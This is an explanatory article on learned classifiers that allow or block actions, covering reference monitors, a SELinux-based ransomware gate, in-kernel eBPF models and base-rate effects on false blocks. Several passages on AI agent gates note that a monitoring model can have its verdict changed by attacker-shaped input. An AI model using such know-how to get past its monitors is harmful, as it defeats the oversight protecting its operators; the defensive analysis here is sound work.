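# Learned classifiers that allow or block actions: false positives, blocking thresholds and fallback behaviour in security enforcement

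## What changes when a classifier, and not a rule, decides whether an action is allowed?

Computer systems check many actions before carrying them out. An operating system checks whether a user may open a file, and a company's firewall checks whether a request may enter its network. The sequence of checks an action must pass is the enforcement path. Traditionally, an administrator writes these checks as fixed rules. Many security products now add a learned classifier to the path. This is a machine-learning model, trained on examples of harmful and legitimate behaviour, that estimates how likely each new action is to be harmful. Antivirus software uses such models to decide whether a program may run, and developers use them to approve or block the commands of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating a computer.

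Rules and classifiers fail in different ways. By the mid-1970s, security engineers had worked out what they expected of a check that allows or blocks actions, and they had rules in mind.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a user who was authorized to log in and write programs, and who used them to reach other people's data. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) concluded for an expert panel that the commercial systems of the day could not withstand such a user. The panel recommended a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson drew the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file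 or device, and entries such as "read" or "write".

The report set three requirements for a working reference monitor. It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter it can make it approve anything. The system must invoke it on every access. If some programs escape the check, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements. The monitor must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

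Anderson showed how security failed on an existing system, the Honeywell 635 computer. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system to read or write a disk, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system could not be relied on as the monitor itself, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

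### Refusing by default

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Two of them restate Anderson's requirements and add reasons. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, because flaws that allow improper access do not show up in normal use and have to be found by reading the code line by line. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. If a system stores an earlier approval to save time, it must update the stored result when the permission changes.

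Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless something explicitly permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credited the principle to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, argued that mistakes in a permission-based check are easier to notice because they cause refusals. Suppose a payroll file has a list of the people who may open it. If the administrator leaves someone out by mistake, that person is refused and complains, and the administrator corrects the list. If the file instead has a list of the people who may not open it, anyone left out by mistake can still open the file. Nobody complains, and the mistake can go unnoticed for years.

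Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that breaking one of their design principles is a sign of possible trouble and calls for careful review, but they did not regard the principles as absolute. This is a fair way to approach classifiers, which break more than one of the principles.

### What a rule tests and what a classifier estimates

An access rule checks a record of whether somebody has granted this user this operation on this file. A classifier has no such record, so it measures features of the action, such as how many files a program touches and how quickly, and estimates how closely they resemble the harmful examples from its training.

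Designers want that estimate because permissions often don't show whether an action is harmful. Ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, usually runs under the victim's own account. The victim has permission to rewrite her own documents, so every access rule allows what the ransomware does. A backup program that rewrites the same folder has the same permission. The two programs differ only in their behaviour, and no administrator can list in advance every form harmful behaviour will take.

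The drawback is that a classifier normally works by exclusion, so the system allows whatever does not look harmful. Its mistakes then follow the pattern that Saltzer and Schroeder described. People complain when it blocks legitimate work, but an attack it lets through may go unnoticed until the damage appears.

Rules can also be wrong. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) studied hard-deny rules, which block an action regardless of the classifier's decision. They wrote such rules from the explanatory text of five public access policies and compared them with what the policies actually grant. Of 23 rules that one author had transcribed from explicit restrictions, 16 would have blocked something the policy permits. This usually happened because a restriction like "only managers may approve" applied to one section of the policy,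 while a rule in another section gave the same right to someone else. Without a check, the sets of rules would have blocked between 16% and 78% of everything the policies grant.

They could still find these errors by checking every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy, and then discard the faulty rules. This worked because the policy determined the right answer for every request. No such complete set of answers exists for whether a program is harmful, and for mathematical reasons nobody can compile one.

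### Why no procedure recognises every harmful program

The reason comes from Fred Cohen's work on computer viruses. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly in changed form. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) had already proved that no procedure can tell viruses from all other programs without error.

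The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a procedure D can read any program and always correctly determine whether it is a virus. An attacker can then write a program that contains D and runs it on the program's own code. If D classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D classifies the program as harmless, the program infects other files, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so no such D exists.

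Watching what programs do does not avoid the problem, because a virus uses the same system services as legitimate software. Cohen noted that a compiler which compiles a new version of itself meets the definition of a virus. Whether a particular run of the compiler is an attack depends on its input, and judging the input is the original problem again. In a more practical version of the result, Cohen showed that although a defender can detect any particular virus, an attacker can get past any particular detector. If the detector looks for the line "1234567" at the start of a file, the attacker can change the line to "123456".

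Cohen responded by accepting errors. A defender could look for events that are rare in normal use and report them once they pass a threshold, even though this would flag some harmless programs and miss some viruses. A learned classifier works the same way, but uses a model instead of Cohen's simple counts.

The proof does not establish how often a detector will be wrong. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) addresses both the limit and how often it applies. Any checker that always correctly decides whether a program will do something forbidden within a given number of steps needs, on some programs, about as long as running the program would take. A learned classifier answers much faster, so it must either err on some programs or abstain and pass the decision to another rule or a person. Adding randomness to the checker does not help.

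Pérez-Acle then generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated computer, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A test that checked only the first eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs at the longest length tried, 24 instructions, while a 128-step test missed none at any length. Random programs therefore rarely defeat a reasonable test. This is reassuring about accidents but much less so about attacks, because an attacker chooses which program to submit.

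The limit applies to rules as well as models, so it does not settle which to use. The designer must still choose which errors to accept. The Linux kernel accepts small add-on programs through a mechanism named eBPF, and its verifier admits only those it can prove safe. The verifier is designed to err only by refusing safe programs, which is the fail-safe kind of error. A learned classifier does not prove programs safe, and it can both block safe ones and allow unsafe ones. But it can handle ordinary software, most of which would be refused if proof of safety were required.

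### Detection and enforcement

A system can respond to a classifier's output with detection alone or with prevention as well. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes this distinction in Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) and in a bulletin that summarises it, *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007). Intrusion detection means monitoring events, analysing them for signs of an incident, and reporting. An intrusion prevention system does the same and can also try to stop the incident. One product often does both, and administrators can usually switch prevention on or off for each type of alert. NIST drafted a revision of the guide in 2012 but never finalised it.

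A classifier's mistakes have different consequences when it blocks actions than when it only raises alerts, even if the model is the same. A false block stops the work of someone who may not know why it happened or be able to undo it, whereas an analyst can dismiss a false alert in a few minutes or ignore it. Late or missing verdicts also matter more. An analyst can read an alert an hour later, but a program waiting to write a file needs an answer at once, so the designer must decide whether to allow or block the write when no answer comes.

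Many research systems that look like gates are detectors in this sense. *Building a Robust Risk-Based Access Control System* (Begovic, Al-Ali and Malluhi, 2026) reviews ransomware defences that collect evidence inside the Linux kernel, and notes that most of them respond by raising an alert or acting from outside the kernel, which weakens their control over the write. The paper's own system blocks the write, and is a convenient example for introducing the terms needed to discuss such gates.

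### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

Begovic and colleagues' system records which kernel functions a program calls and how much data it reads and writes. A model turns 36 such measurements into a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning the action is more likely to be harmful. The gate blocks any action that scores at or above the blocking threshold, here 0.50. A gate may also have a lower threshold that only raises an alert. In the published tests, the backup program rsync scored 0.07 and kept its permission to write files. Three families of real Linux ransomware scored 0.98 or 0.99, and the model triggered a block within 28 milliseconds, after at most 20 kilobytes.

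The gate is correct when it allows a legitimate action or blocks a harmful one. It can also make a false block, which stops a legitimate action, or a miss, which allows a harmful one. To show how the rates work with invented counts, suppose 1,000 programs try to rewrite files and 20 of them are ransomware.

| | Gate blocks | Gate allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware (20) | 18 correct blocks | 2 misses |
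| Legitimate programs (980) | 10 false blocks | 970 correctly allowed |

The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate actions that the gate blocks, here 10 of 980, or about 1%. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that it allows, here 2 of 20, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all actions reaching the gate that are harmful, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of blocked actions that are harmful, here 18 of 28, or 64%. More than a third of the blocked actions are therefore legitimate, even though the gate blocks only about 1% of legitimate actions. Precision falls much further when attacks make up less than 2% of actions, as they nearly always do.

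Lowering the blocking threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work, and raising it does the reverse. NIST (2003) therefore warned testers to measure the false-positive rate and the miss rate with the same configuration, since a vendor could otherwise tune the system for each test.

Begovic and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of about 1–2% for their model on programs that do no encryption. The false blocks came mostly from archiving with tar, synchronising files with rsync, and building software. These all touch many files in short bursts, much as ransomware does, so the rsync that scored 0.07 in one run can cross the threshold in another. This overlap is a known difficulty, and *DEFEAT* (2026), which describes a Windows ransomware detector, deliberately includes encryption and compression tools among its legitimate test programs because they produce similar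 file activity.

In another of the team's tests, the encryption tool OpenSSL scored 0.94 when an authorised user ran it on her own documents. It scored 0.95 when the same user ran it on a shared folder where she had no permission to encrypt, and 0.95 again when a different, unauthorised user ran it. The gate allowed the first case and blocked the other two, which it could do only because an administrator had written down who may encrypt what, and where. The model had learned to recognise encryption, but its inputs did not include whether the encryption was authorised.

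### The requirements that a learned model strains

Engineers can meet Anderson's requirement of complete invocation with a model as they would with a rule, by connecting it to every access. A model strains the requirement indirectly, because the delay and processor load that come with it tempt an operator to exempt some of the traffic. Saha and colleagues (2026), who built a gate for AI agents with no model in the decision path, argued in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that the delay of consulting a model confines many existing guardrails to conversational turns and leaves individual tool calls unchecked. The prototype of Begovic and colleagues often drove processor cores to 95–100% load, mainly through collecting and preparing the data.

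A classifier is harder to tamper-proof than a rule. Engineers can protect the model's files and run it in a separate process, but the model still has to read something that the attacker produced. For AI agents, *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) concludes that the monitor must sit outside the agent's own model, because that model receives the rules in its instructions through the same input as untrusted data. The paper adds that this is not sufficient, because a second model acting as the monitor still receives text that the agent controls. An attacker who can shape the input may be able to change the verdict without modifying the monitor. Attackers can also tamper with the training data.

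Using a classifier most weakens the requirement that people can verify the monitor, partly because classifiers can be large, but also because there is no specification to verify them against. An engineer could read every branch of a small decision tree and still lack one. With an access rule, a tester can check whether the program returns "yes" exactly when the table contains the permission. The corresponding question for a classifier is whether it returns "harmful" exactly when the action is harmful, and Cohen's proof rules out a general procedure for answering that. Testing gives useful error rates on a sample, but Anderson asked for tests whose completeness someone could assure. A gate without a model can also fall short. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their gate can be verified only through a text-matching check that an adversary can bypass, and that it is only partly tamper-proof.

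Many designers therefore keep the classifier outside the trusted computing base, the set of components on which a system's security guarantees depend. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) puts the policy engine and the sandbox inside it and leaves language models and heuristic classifiers outside, because their outputs may be wrong or influenced by an adversary. The guarantee then covers how the system acts on a verdict, even if the verdict is wrong. The system must still turn the classifier's uncertain score into a decision to allow or block. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) observes that existing deterministic enforcement can use such noisy judgements only through ad hoc thresholds.

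In Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati's design, a small verified component applies the hard-deny rules after the classifier proposes a decision. They proved that if this component sees each request accurately, it never grants anything on the hard-deny list, even if an attacker controls the classifier entirely. They also proved that for requests outside the list, the system grants unsafe access exactly as often as the classifier would alone.

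## How is a classifier connected to an allow-or-deny decision?

A classifier only produces a score. Other software has to collect the measurements the model needs, compare the score with the blocking threshold, and get the operating system to refuse the action. Begovic and colleagues built a Linux ransomware gate that does all of this, and they timed the process from start to finish.

### From kernel activity to a score

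The gate gets its data from ftrace, a tracing tool that comes with the Linux kernel. In the mode the team used, ftrace records which kernel functions run during a program's execution and which function called which. A collector program reads this record and turns it into numbers.

Begovic and colleagues began with 113 candidate measurements and kept 36. Seven describe resource use, such as processor load, memory, and bytes read and written, and 27 count how often particular kernel functions run. The last two treat the record as a network of functions linked by calls. Betweenness measures how often a function lies on the paths between other functions, and clustering measures how closely a function's neighbours are linked to each other. The team included these two because encryption often produces deeply nested calls.

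Two detectors use the same 36 measurements. One is an XGBoost model, which estimates the probability that the program is encrypting data. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The other is a shallow decision tree that people can read as a short set of rules. The gate blocks if either detector flags the program.

The rules originally used only two measurements: the program's memory use and how often it released file locks. Adding a third barely improved accuracy on the team's dataset, but two proved too few in tests with simulated workloads. One test program encrypted 4 kilobytes at a time and paused for 16 milliseconds in between. It scored 0.58, below the threshold of 0.80 in that test, so the rules let it through. They would have blocked a harmless disk benchmark, which scored 0.82. When the rules could use all 36 measurements,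 the encrypting program scored 0.91 and the benchmark 0.09. Evaluating the rules then took about 2 microseconds instead of 0.7, out of a total decision time of 15 milliseconds, nearly all of which goes into collecting and preparing the data.

### From a score to a refused write

The detectors cannot refuse a write themselves, so the gate relies on SELinux, a security module in the Linux kernel. Red Hat's administrator guide *Using SELinux* explains that SELinux attaches a label to every process and file. Its policy lists what each type of process may do to each type of file, and SELinux refuses anything not listed. SELinux checks this policy only after the ordinary file permissions have allowed the access. Ransomware running under the victim's own account passes the ordinary check, but SELinux can still stop it.

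Begovic and colleagues defined a type, or domain, called encryption_t for the processes that the gate controls. One policy rule lets these processes write to the user's files only while two switches, which SELinux calls booleans, are both off. The model controls one boolean and the rules control the other. Debian's *Conditional Statements*, a reference page for the team's policy language, contains an example of the same form, in which a media program may record sound only while two booleans are off.

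When ransomware starts in this domain, the following happens:

1. The ransomware writes to its first file. Both booleans are off, so the kernel allows the write.
2. The collector processes the trace, and the two detectors evaluate the measurements.
3. The model's score reaches 0.50, a threshold that the team chose after also trying 0.30 and 0.70, or the rules find a match.
4. A daemon, which is a program running in the background, turns on the boolean for that detector.
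5. The rule that allowed writing no longer applies, and SELinux refuses the next attempt to write. The process can still read and execute files.

SELinux normally denies any action that no rule allows, as the fail-safe default requires. The conditional rule reverses this for the processes that the gate controls, which may write until a detector flags them. An administrator can also allowlist specific combinations of user, program and folder, which is how the gate let an authorised user encrypt her own documents with OpenSSL. The published design would also multiply the score by a weight for file sensitivity, so the same score could lead to a block in one folder but not in another. The prototype's daemon only compares the model's probability with the threshold.

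### What passes before the verdict

The team measured the delay from the first attempted write until the block took effect. It ran the tests on a laptop with 64 GiB of memory.

| | Model | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to a block | 24–31 ms | 10–19 ms |
| 95th percentile | 55 ms | 35 ms |
| Data written before the block | 16–20 KB | 10–12 KB |
| Processor load | 62%, with spikes to 100% | 50%, with spikes of 95–100% |
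| Memory in use | about 32–35 GiB | about 30–32 GiB |

The prototype therefore took up about half of the laptop's memory. Begovic and colleagues attribute most of the overhead to unoptimised scripts that process the trace outside the kernel, and expect a version inside the kernel to use far less. They consider the prototype acceptable for an analyst's workstation or a powerful server, but not yet for a whole company's computers.

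The ransomware wrote only 20 kilobytes before it was blocked, but a faster program could do much more damage in the same time. The ransomware took 28 milliseconds to write that data, a rate of about 0.7 megabytes per second, while the laptop's drive can write 4 gigabytes per second. Slow programs can also do more damage, because they give the detectors less to notice. In simulations of programs that encrypted slowly or touched few files, the rules took between 1.6 and 3.1 seconds to block. The program that paused for 16 milliseconds after every 4 kilobytes was blocked after 1.6 seconds, by which time it could have written up to about 400 kilobytes.

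The first writes always pass, however fast the system is. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access, and SELinux does check every write call, but the rule it applies reflects only the evidence that the daemons have already processed. The classifier's verdict on a write therefore affects only later writes. This is revocation, in which the system grants permission and then withdraws it. It can also be called delayed mediation, as opposed to synchronous mediation, in which the action waits for the verdict.

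Revocation works only if the operating system can take back access that a program already has. Smalley (2017), one of SELinux's developers, described the limits of this when he proposed a kernel change. SELinux checks permission at every read or write call, even on a file the program already has open, so a policy change takes effect at the next call. A call that has already passed the check may still finish. Memory mapping is a bigger gap, because a program that has mapped a file into its memory can change the file by changing that memory, with no further calls for SELinux to check. Smalley's change, which the maintainers accepted, lets a policy forbid the mapping of particular files.

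Begovic and colleagues describe withdrawing only the permissions to write and append, so ransomware that had mapped a file into memory before the block could probably keep changing it. One of their simulated programs encrypted through mapped memory, and the rules took 2.9 seconds to block it, long enough to map many files.

A gate can avoid some of this by returning its decision while the program waits. Haesbaert describes one way to do this in a product for Linux containers from the security company Elastic. A small program that uses eBPF, the kernel's add-on mechanism, can run where the kernel makes a security check and return an error that makes the operation fail. Older kernels and some types of processor do not support this use of eBPF, so Elastic also explored killing the process.

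Killing the process is less precise. According to the documentation of Tetragon, another eBPF-based enforcement tool, killing a process during a write ends the process immediately, but the data may still reach the file. Killing the process also prevents further changes through mapped memory, which withdrawing a permission does not. However, a false block then destroys the user's unsaved work.

A classifier that judges behaviour has little evidence about a program that has just started, so it will probably allow the program's first write, even if synchronous mediation makes every write wait for a verdict. Begovic and colleagues mention earlier research that takes a different approach to this problem. One access-control system postpones decisions and can undo changes to files, and a file system called GuardFS can slow down suspicious access.

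### How far one block reaches

A gate also needs a defined scope for its blocks. Begovic and colleagues considered an attacker who makes a legitimate program behave like ransomware so that the gate blocks it. They argued that the harm would stay small because the gate cannot block critical services such as databases and backups, which run outside the encryption_t domain, and because a denial within the domain affects only the process that triggered it.

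The first reason holds, but it leaves those services unprotected by the gate. The second conflicts with the SELinux documentation. Walsh's manual page *booleans(8)* describes booleans as switches that turn conditional rules in the policy on or off, and it mentions no setting for an individual process. Gentoo Wiki's *Using SELinux booleans* explains that changing a boolean immediately changes the active rules on the system. The kernel code works the same way. Smalley's *selinux*, a note on a later change to that code, describes how the kernel prepares a modified copy of the affected parts of the policy and then swaps it into place.

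The rules apply to types of process, so when the daemon turns on the model's boolean, every process in the encryption_t domain, including those the model scored as harmless, loses permission to write to user files.

The team's tests were unlikely to reveal this, because the test harness attached the detectors to one workload at a time. For a real deployment, Begovic and colleagues propose that SELinux automatically place untrusted programs in the domain, such as those started from a downloads or temporary folder. If a user has downloaded a photo editor and a tool for unpacking archives, both would run in that domain. If the model then misclassifies the unpacking as encryption, neither program can save files. The model wrongly blocked about 1–2% of ordinary activity in the tests, so this could happen fairly often.

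The block may also last a long time. Begovic and colleagues do not specify when the daemons turn a boolean off. According to Walsh, a changed value is not permanent by default, so restarting the computer would clear it. Until then, an administrator might have to clear it by hand. An attacker could also deliberately stop the other programs in the domain from saving by running any program that looks like ransomware.

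If the gate blocks only one process, ransomware that divides its work among several processes can continue in the others until the classifier has gathered enough evidence about each of them. Blocking the whole domain stops them all at once. The best scope therefore depends on whether the designer worries more about false blocks or about attacks that spread across processes, and a single on/off switch for the whole domain doesn't let the designer adjust the scope.

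### Other places for the model

Designers can put the model elsewhere, and the position determines most of what the gate can do.

| Where the model runs | What it can see | How long it has | What a block applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a daemon that controls SELinux booleans | Kernel function calls and resource use | Any time, but writes continue until the verdict | Every process in the domain |
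| Inside the kernel | File events and the data being written | Less than a microsecond per event in tests | One operation, process, user account or folder |
| In a cloud service asked before a program starts | The program file and its history on other machines | As long as a person will wait for the program to open | That file, on every machine that asks |
| In a web proxy | The address and sometimes the content of a request | As long as a page can reasonably take to load | One request, or all requests to that address |
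| In the access policy | Facts about the user, the resource and the operation | The time for which a request can wait | That request, and every later one like it |

### Inside the kernel

Running the model where the events happen gives the shortest path from evidence to decision. *Ransomware Detection Using Machine Learning in the Linux Kernel* (Brodzik, Malec-Kruszyński and colleagues, 2024) does this with eBPF. Its program watches chosen folders, such as a database's storage. For each process, it counts events such as opening, reading, renaming and deleting files. For each write, it also calculates how random the data looks, because encrypted data is almost indistinguishable from random data. Compressed data looks similar, so this measure alone would not be enough.

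The kernel severely limits the model. eBPF programs cannot use floating-point numbers, the usual format for fractions, so the team converted every value to fixed-point numbers, which are stored as scaled whole numbers. For example, 0.37 might be stored as 370 and later divided by 1,000. The decision tree has 97 nodes, and the neural network has only 113 parameters. Brodzik and colleagues consider large neural networks close to impossible in eBPF.

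They also left out the last step of the neural network, the sigmoid function, which converts the network's raw output z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This does not affect the decisions. The score rises whenever z rises, so the score is at least t exactly when z is at least ln(t / (1 − t)). For a threshold of 0.50 that value is 0, so the program only has to check whether z is negative.

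The team tested both models on ten samples of Linux ransomware, together with simulated users who read, wrote and deleted files. It ran each model in Python, in the faster language C, and in eBPF. The first two run outside the kernel.

| | Decision tree, mean time per event | Neural network, mean time per event |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 167,183 ns | 94,996 ns |
| C | 818 ns | 1,062 ns |
| eBPF | 115 ns | 220 ns |

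On a server with 100,000 such events per second, the eBPF tree would use about 1% of one processor core, while the Python version would need almost 17 cores.

The tree was about as accurate in eBPF as in Python, with macro F1 scores of 0.998 and 0.997. Macro F1 combines precision and recall (the share of harmful events that the model catches) and averages the result over the harmful and harmless classes. Both scores come from a test with a single, fairly simple simulation of legitimate use, in which about two thirds of the events were malicious, whereas almost all events on a real server are harmless. Brodzik and colleagues call for tests with more varied traffic that would hide the ransomware better.

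The 115 nanoseconds cover the processing of one event, so they are not comparable with the 28 milliseconds that Begovic and colleagues' model typically needed. Brodzik and colleagues did not measure how many events their model needs before it recognises an attack, or how much data the ransomware encrypts in that time. They also did not test blocking, but they suggest that a gate could stop the process, lock the user account or withdraw access to a folder.

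Their C versions ran outside the kernel but needed only about a microsecond per event on average, so running a model outside the kernel need not add milliseconds. The large delay in Begovic and colleagues' prototype comes mainly from reading the detailed function trace and calculating with it. Moving only the model into the kernel would therefore save very little.

Kernel developers have considered more general support for models. Dubeyko (2026), in *Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel*, argues that running models directly in the kernel is currently very problematic, because converting a model to work without floating-point numbers could make it inaccurate and running it could slow down the whole system. Brodzik and colleagues' results suggest that the loss of accuracy is manageable for very small models, but they do not show whether it is for large ones.

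Dubeyko, an engineer at IBM, proposes a library that runs the model in an ordinary process outside the kernel. A proxy inside the kernel sends data to the model and receives its recommendations. The proxy can switch between four modes. In learning mode it tests the model's recommendations on some operations, and in collaboration mode it applies them to half of the operations. In recommendation mode it relies on a model that has proved better than the human-written method. In emergency mode, for instance under very high load, it does not use the model.

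Dubeyko designed the library for tuning the kernel, such as deciding when a file system should clean up unused space, not for security. In tuning, a bad recommendation slows the system somewhat, and the kernel can measure the slowdown and return to the old method. A security gate rarely gets such feedback, because a missed attack may go unnoticed until much later. Ignoring the model under high load would also be risky, because ransomware itself creates high load.

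### Before a program starts or a request leaves

A gate can also request a verdict from a cloud service before a program runs, as Smart App Control does in Windows 11. The service can use a model far too large for the kernel and information that no single computer has, such as how many other machines have run the same file without trouble. People usually accept a short wait when they open a program, so the decision can be synchronous, with the program held until the verdict arrives.

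The disadvantage is that the model classifies the file, not what the program later does. Brodzik and colleagues assumed an attacker who has taken over a developer's account and may use a series of commands or a script that runs ordinary administrative tools. Checking each program file would find only legitimate software. A single error can also stop the same program on thousands of computers, because if the service wrongly classifies a file as malicious, every computer that checks that file with the service blocks it.

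A sandbox is an isolated virtual machine where a suspicious program can run without doing harm, so a model can judge some of its behaviour before it runs on the real computer. Begovic and colleagues built one to compare with their own prototype, using a model that read the program's system calls. The sandbox took longer to decide and used more resources. They also point out that a program's timing can differ between a virtual machine and a real computer.

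A web proxy, which passes on requests between a company's users and the internet, can hold each request until the classifier returns a verdict. The proxy can read the address, but most web traffic is encrypted, so it can usually read the content only if the company has set it up to decrypt the traffic. The proxy can block a single request, so wrongly blocking one download need not interrupt anything else. If it instead adds the address to a list of blocked sites, one wrong verdict affects everyone who uses that site.

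### Learning the access policy from logs

In all of these designs, a classifier looks for harmful behaviour or files alongside the normal access rules. A classifier can also replace those rules. Under attribute-based access control, a system decides each request from facts about the user, the resource, the operation and the circumstances. For example, a hospital might let nurses read the records of patients on their own ward. According to Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, organisations increasingly derive such rules from logs of past requests, a practice researchers call policy mining, instead of writing them by hand.

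Mined rules are approximations, so some requests match no rule and others match rules that contradict each other. A classifier can decide those cases. In deep-learning-based access control, a neural network trained on the logs decides every request itself.

Unlike the ransomware model when it scored OpenSSL, a learned policy has information about who is requesting access and to which file, but not about what the program does with the file afterwards. Ransomware that runs under the victim's account requests files that the victim may change, so a policy that has learned her normal permissions will grant the requests. The two kinds of model therefore cannot replace each other.

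A model trained on access logs can learn the old system's mistakes, because the logs record what that system allowed. If an employee kept access to a folder after changing departments, that access looks normal in the logs. A false block will also usually recur each time the same user makes the same request, and it can affect colleagues with similar attributes.

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati point out that mined policies normally deny any request that no rule allows. A classifier combined with such a policy has nothing left to decide. To leave it the uncertain cases, the designer needs a rule set that contains both permit and deny rules and abstains when none applies.

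An obvious way to build such a set is to rank many candidate rules and keep the best ones up to a fixed number. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tried this on four policies, with three limits on the number of rules and the two most common ways of ranking. In all 24 cases, the resulting set contained only deny rules, so it denied every request it covered. Permitted requests were so much rarer than denied ones that the permit rules ranked too low to be kept. They note that this failure is easy to overlook in security, where a system that denies many requests can seem merely strict.

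They then compared the rules with a classifier on the requests that the rules covered. On one real policy, from an electronic-document system, with four of the five ways of selecting rules, either the rules or the classifier produced fewer false blocks and the other produced fewer misses. The fifth way, which deliberately balanced permitting and denying rules, produced fewer of both errors than the classifier, but only for one of the four versions of the classifier and for certain amounts of error in the logs. On a second real policy, every way of selecting rules produced fewer false blocks but more misses than the classifier.

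## How much legitimate work does a small false-positive rate block, and what does it cost?

A gate with a false-positive rate of 1% wrongly blocks one legitimate action in a hundred. The more actions it checks, the more legitimate work it stops. The probability that a blocked action is harmful depends on what share of the checked actions are harmful.

Suppose a large company's computers start a million programs a day, and ten of them are malicious. If a classifier blocks 99% of the malicious programs and 1% of the legitimate ones, then on an average day it blocks about ten malicious programs and 10,000 legitimate ones, so only about one blocked program in a thousand is malicious.

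### The base-rate calculation

Precision, the share of blocked actions that are harmful, depends on the base rate b, the share of harmful actions that the gate catches, d, and the false-positive rate f:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all actions that are harmful and blocked, and the denominator adds the share that are legitimate and blocked. In the example b is 0.00001, so 1 − b is almost exactly 1 and the denominator is little more than f. For half of the blocks to be correct, f has to fall to b × d, about one in 100,000.

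| False-positive rate | False blocks per day | Correct blocks per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 10 | 91% |

If each employee starts 100 programs a day, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 causes about one false block per employee per day. At 1 in 100,000, each employee has one about every 1,000 working days, or roughly every four years.

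Reducing false blocks improves precision, the share of blocked actions that are real attacks, much more than catching more attacks does. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, catching 99% of attacks instead of 70% raises precision from 41% to 50%. If the false-positive rate then rises to 1 in 10,000, precision falls to 9%.

Overall accuracy hides this problem. The gate in the example decides correctly 99% of the time, but a gate that allowed everything would be right 99.999% of the time. Test results can also mislead, because researchers usually test on data with far more attacks than a real system receives. Begovic and colleagues balanced their dataset so that half of the recorded activity was encryption, and their ransomware model reached a precision of 97% at its default threshold. With ten attacks in a million actions, a model that catches 97% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate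 actions has a precision of about 0.1%.

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge probabilities, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied this idea to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), which argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system. He developed the argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He began with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people that their false positives outnumber the true ones.

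He then imagined a small site with a few dozen computers, which log about a million records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day leave ten records each, so 20 of the million records come from attacks. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, only 66% of alarms are real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% are real at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the detector catches a more realistic 70% of intrusions, the 66% falls to 58%. Axelsson chose these numbers as reasonable assumptions, since reliable counts of intrusions were hard to find. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions would probably not grow as quickly.

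Axelsson was writing about alarms, which a person reads before anything happens. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research paper, applies the argument to responses. Because hackers are a small share of users, a user who triggers even a good detector may still be more likely to be legitimate than a hacker. Responding to every signal is then expensive, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so the paper analyses policies that wait before responding. A gate can wait only if the action can also wait or somebody can undo it later.

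### Where the calculation comes out differently

The base rate is far higher in some settings. If 40% of a million incoming emails are spam, a filter with the same error rates blocks 396,000 spam messages and 6,000 legitimate ones, a precision of more than 98%. An administrator who reviews the blocked mail will find almost nothing but spam, but any of the 6,000 legitimate messages could be a contract. Precision indicates how far to trust a block, but it doesn't measure the harm to users, which depends on the number of false blocks and what each one stopped.

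A false-positive rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. One false block in 100,000 program launches is rare, but Brodzik and colleagues' classifier, which runs inside the Linux kernel, scores individual file events, and a busy server might produce 100,000 of those per second. If each verdict could trigger a block on its own, the same rate would mean about one false block per second. Designers can combine many verdicts before blocking. Published false-positive rates are comparable only if they count the same thing.

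### How errors add up over a session

A person at work, or an AI agent carrying out a task, takes many actions in a row, and a single false block can interrupt the whole job. Suppose the gate wrongly blocks each legitimate action with probability p and the errors are independent. A session of n legitimate actions then meets at least one false block with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, the chance that 200 legitimate actions in a row all pass is 0.996^200, or about 0.45. About 55% of 200-action sessions therefore have at least one false block.

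| False-positive rate per action | 20 actions | 200 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.4% | 8% | 55% | 98% |
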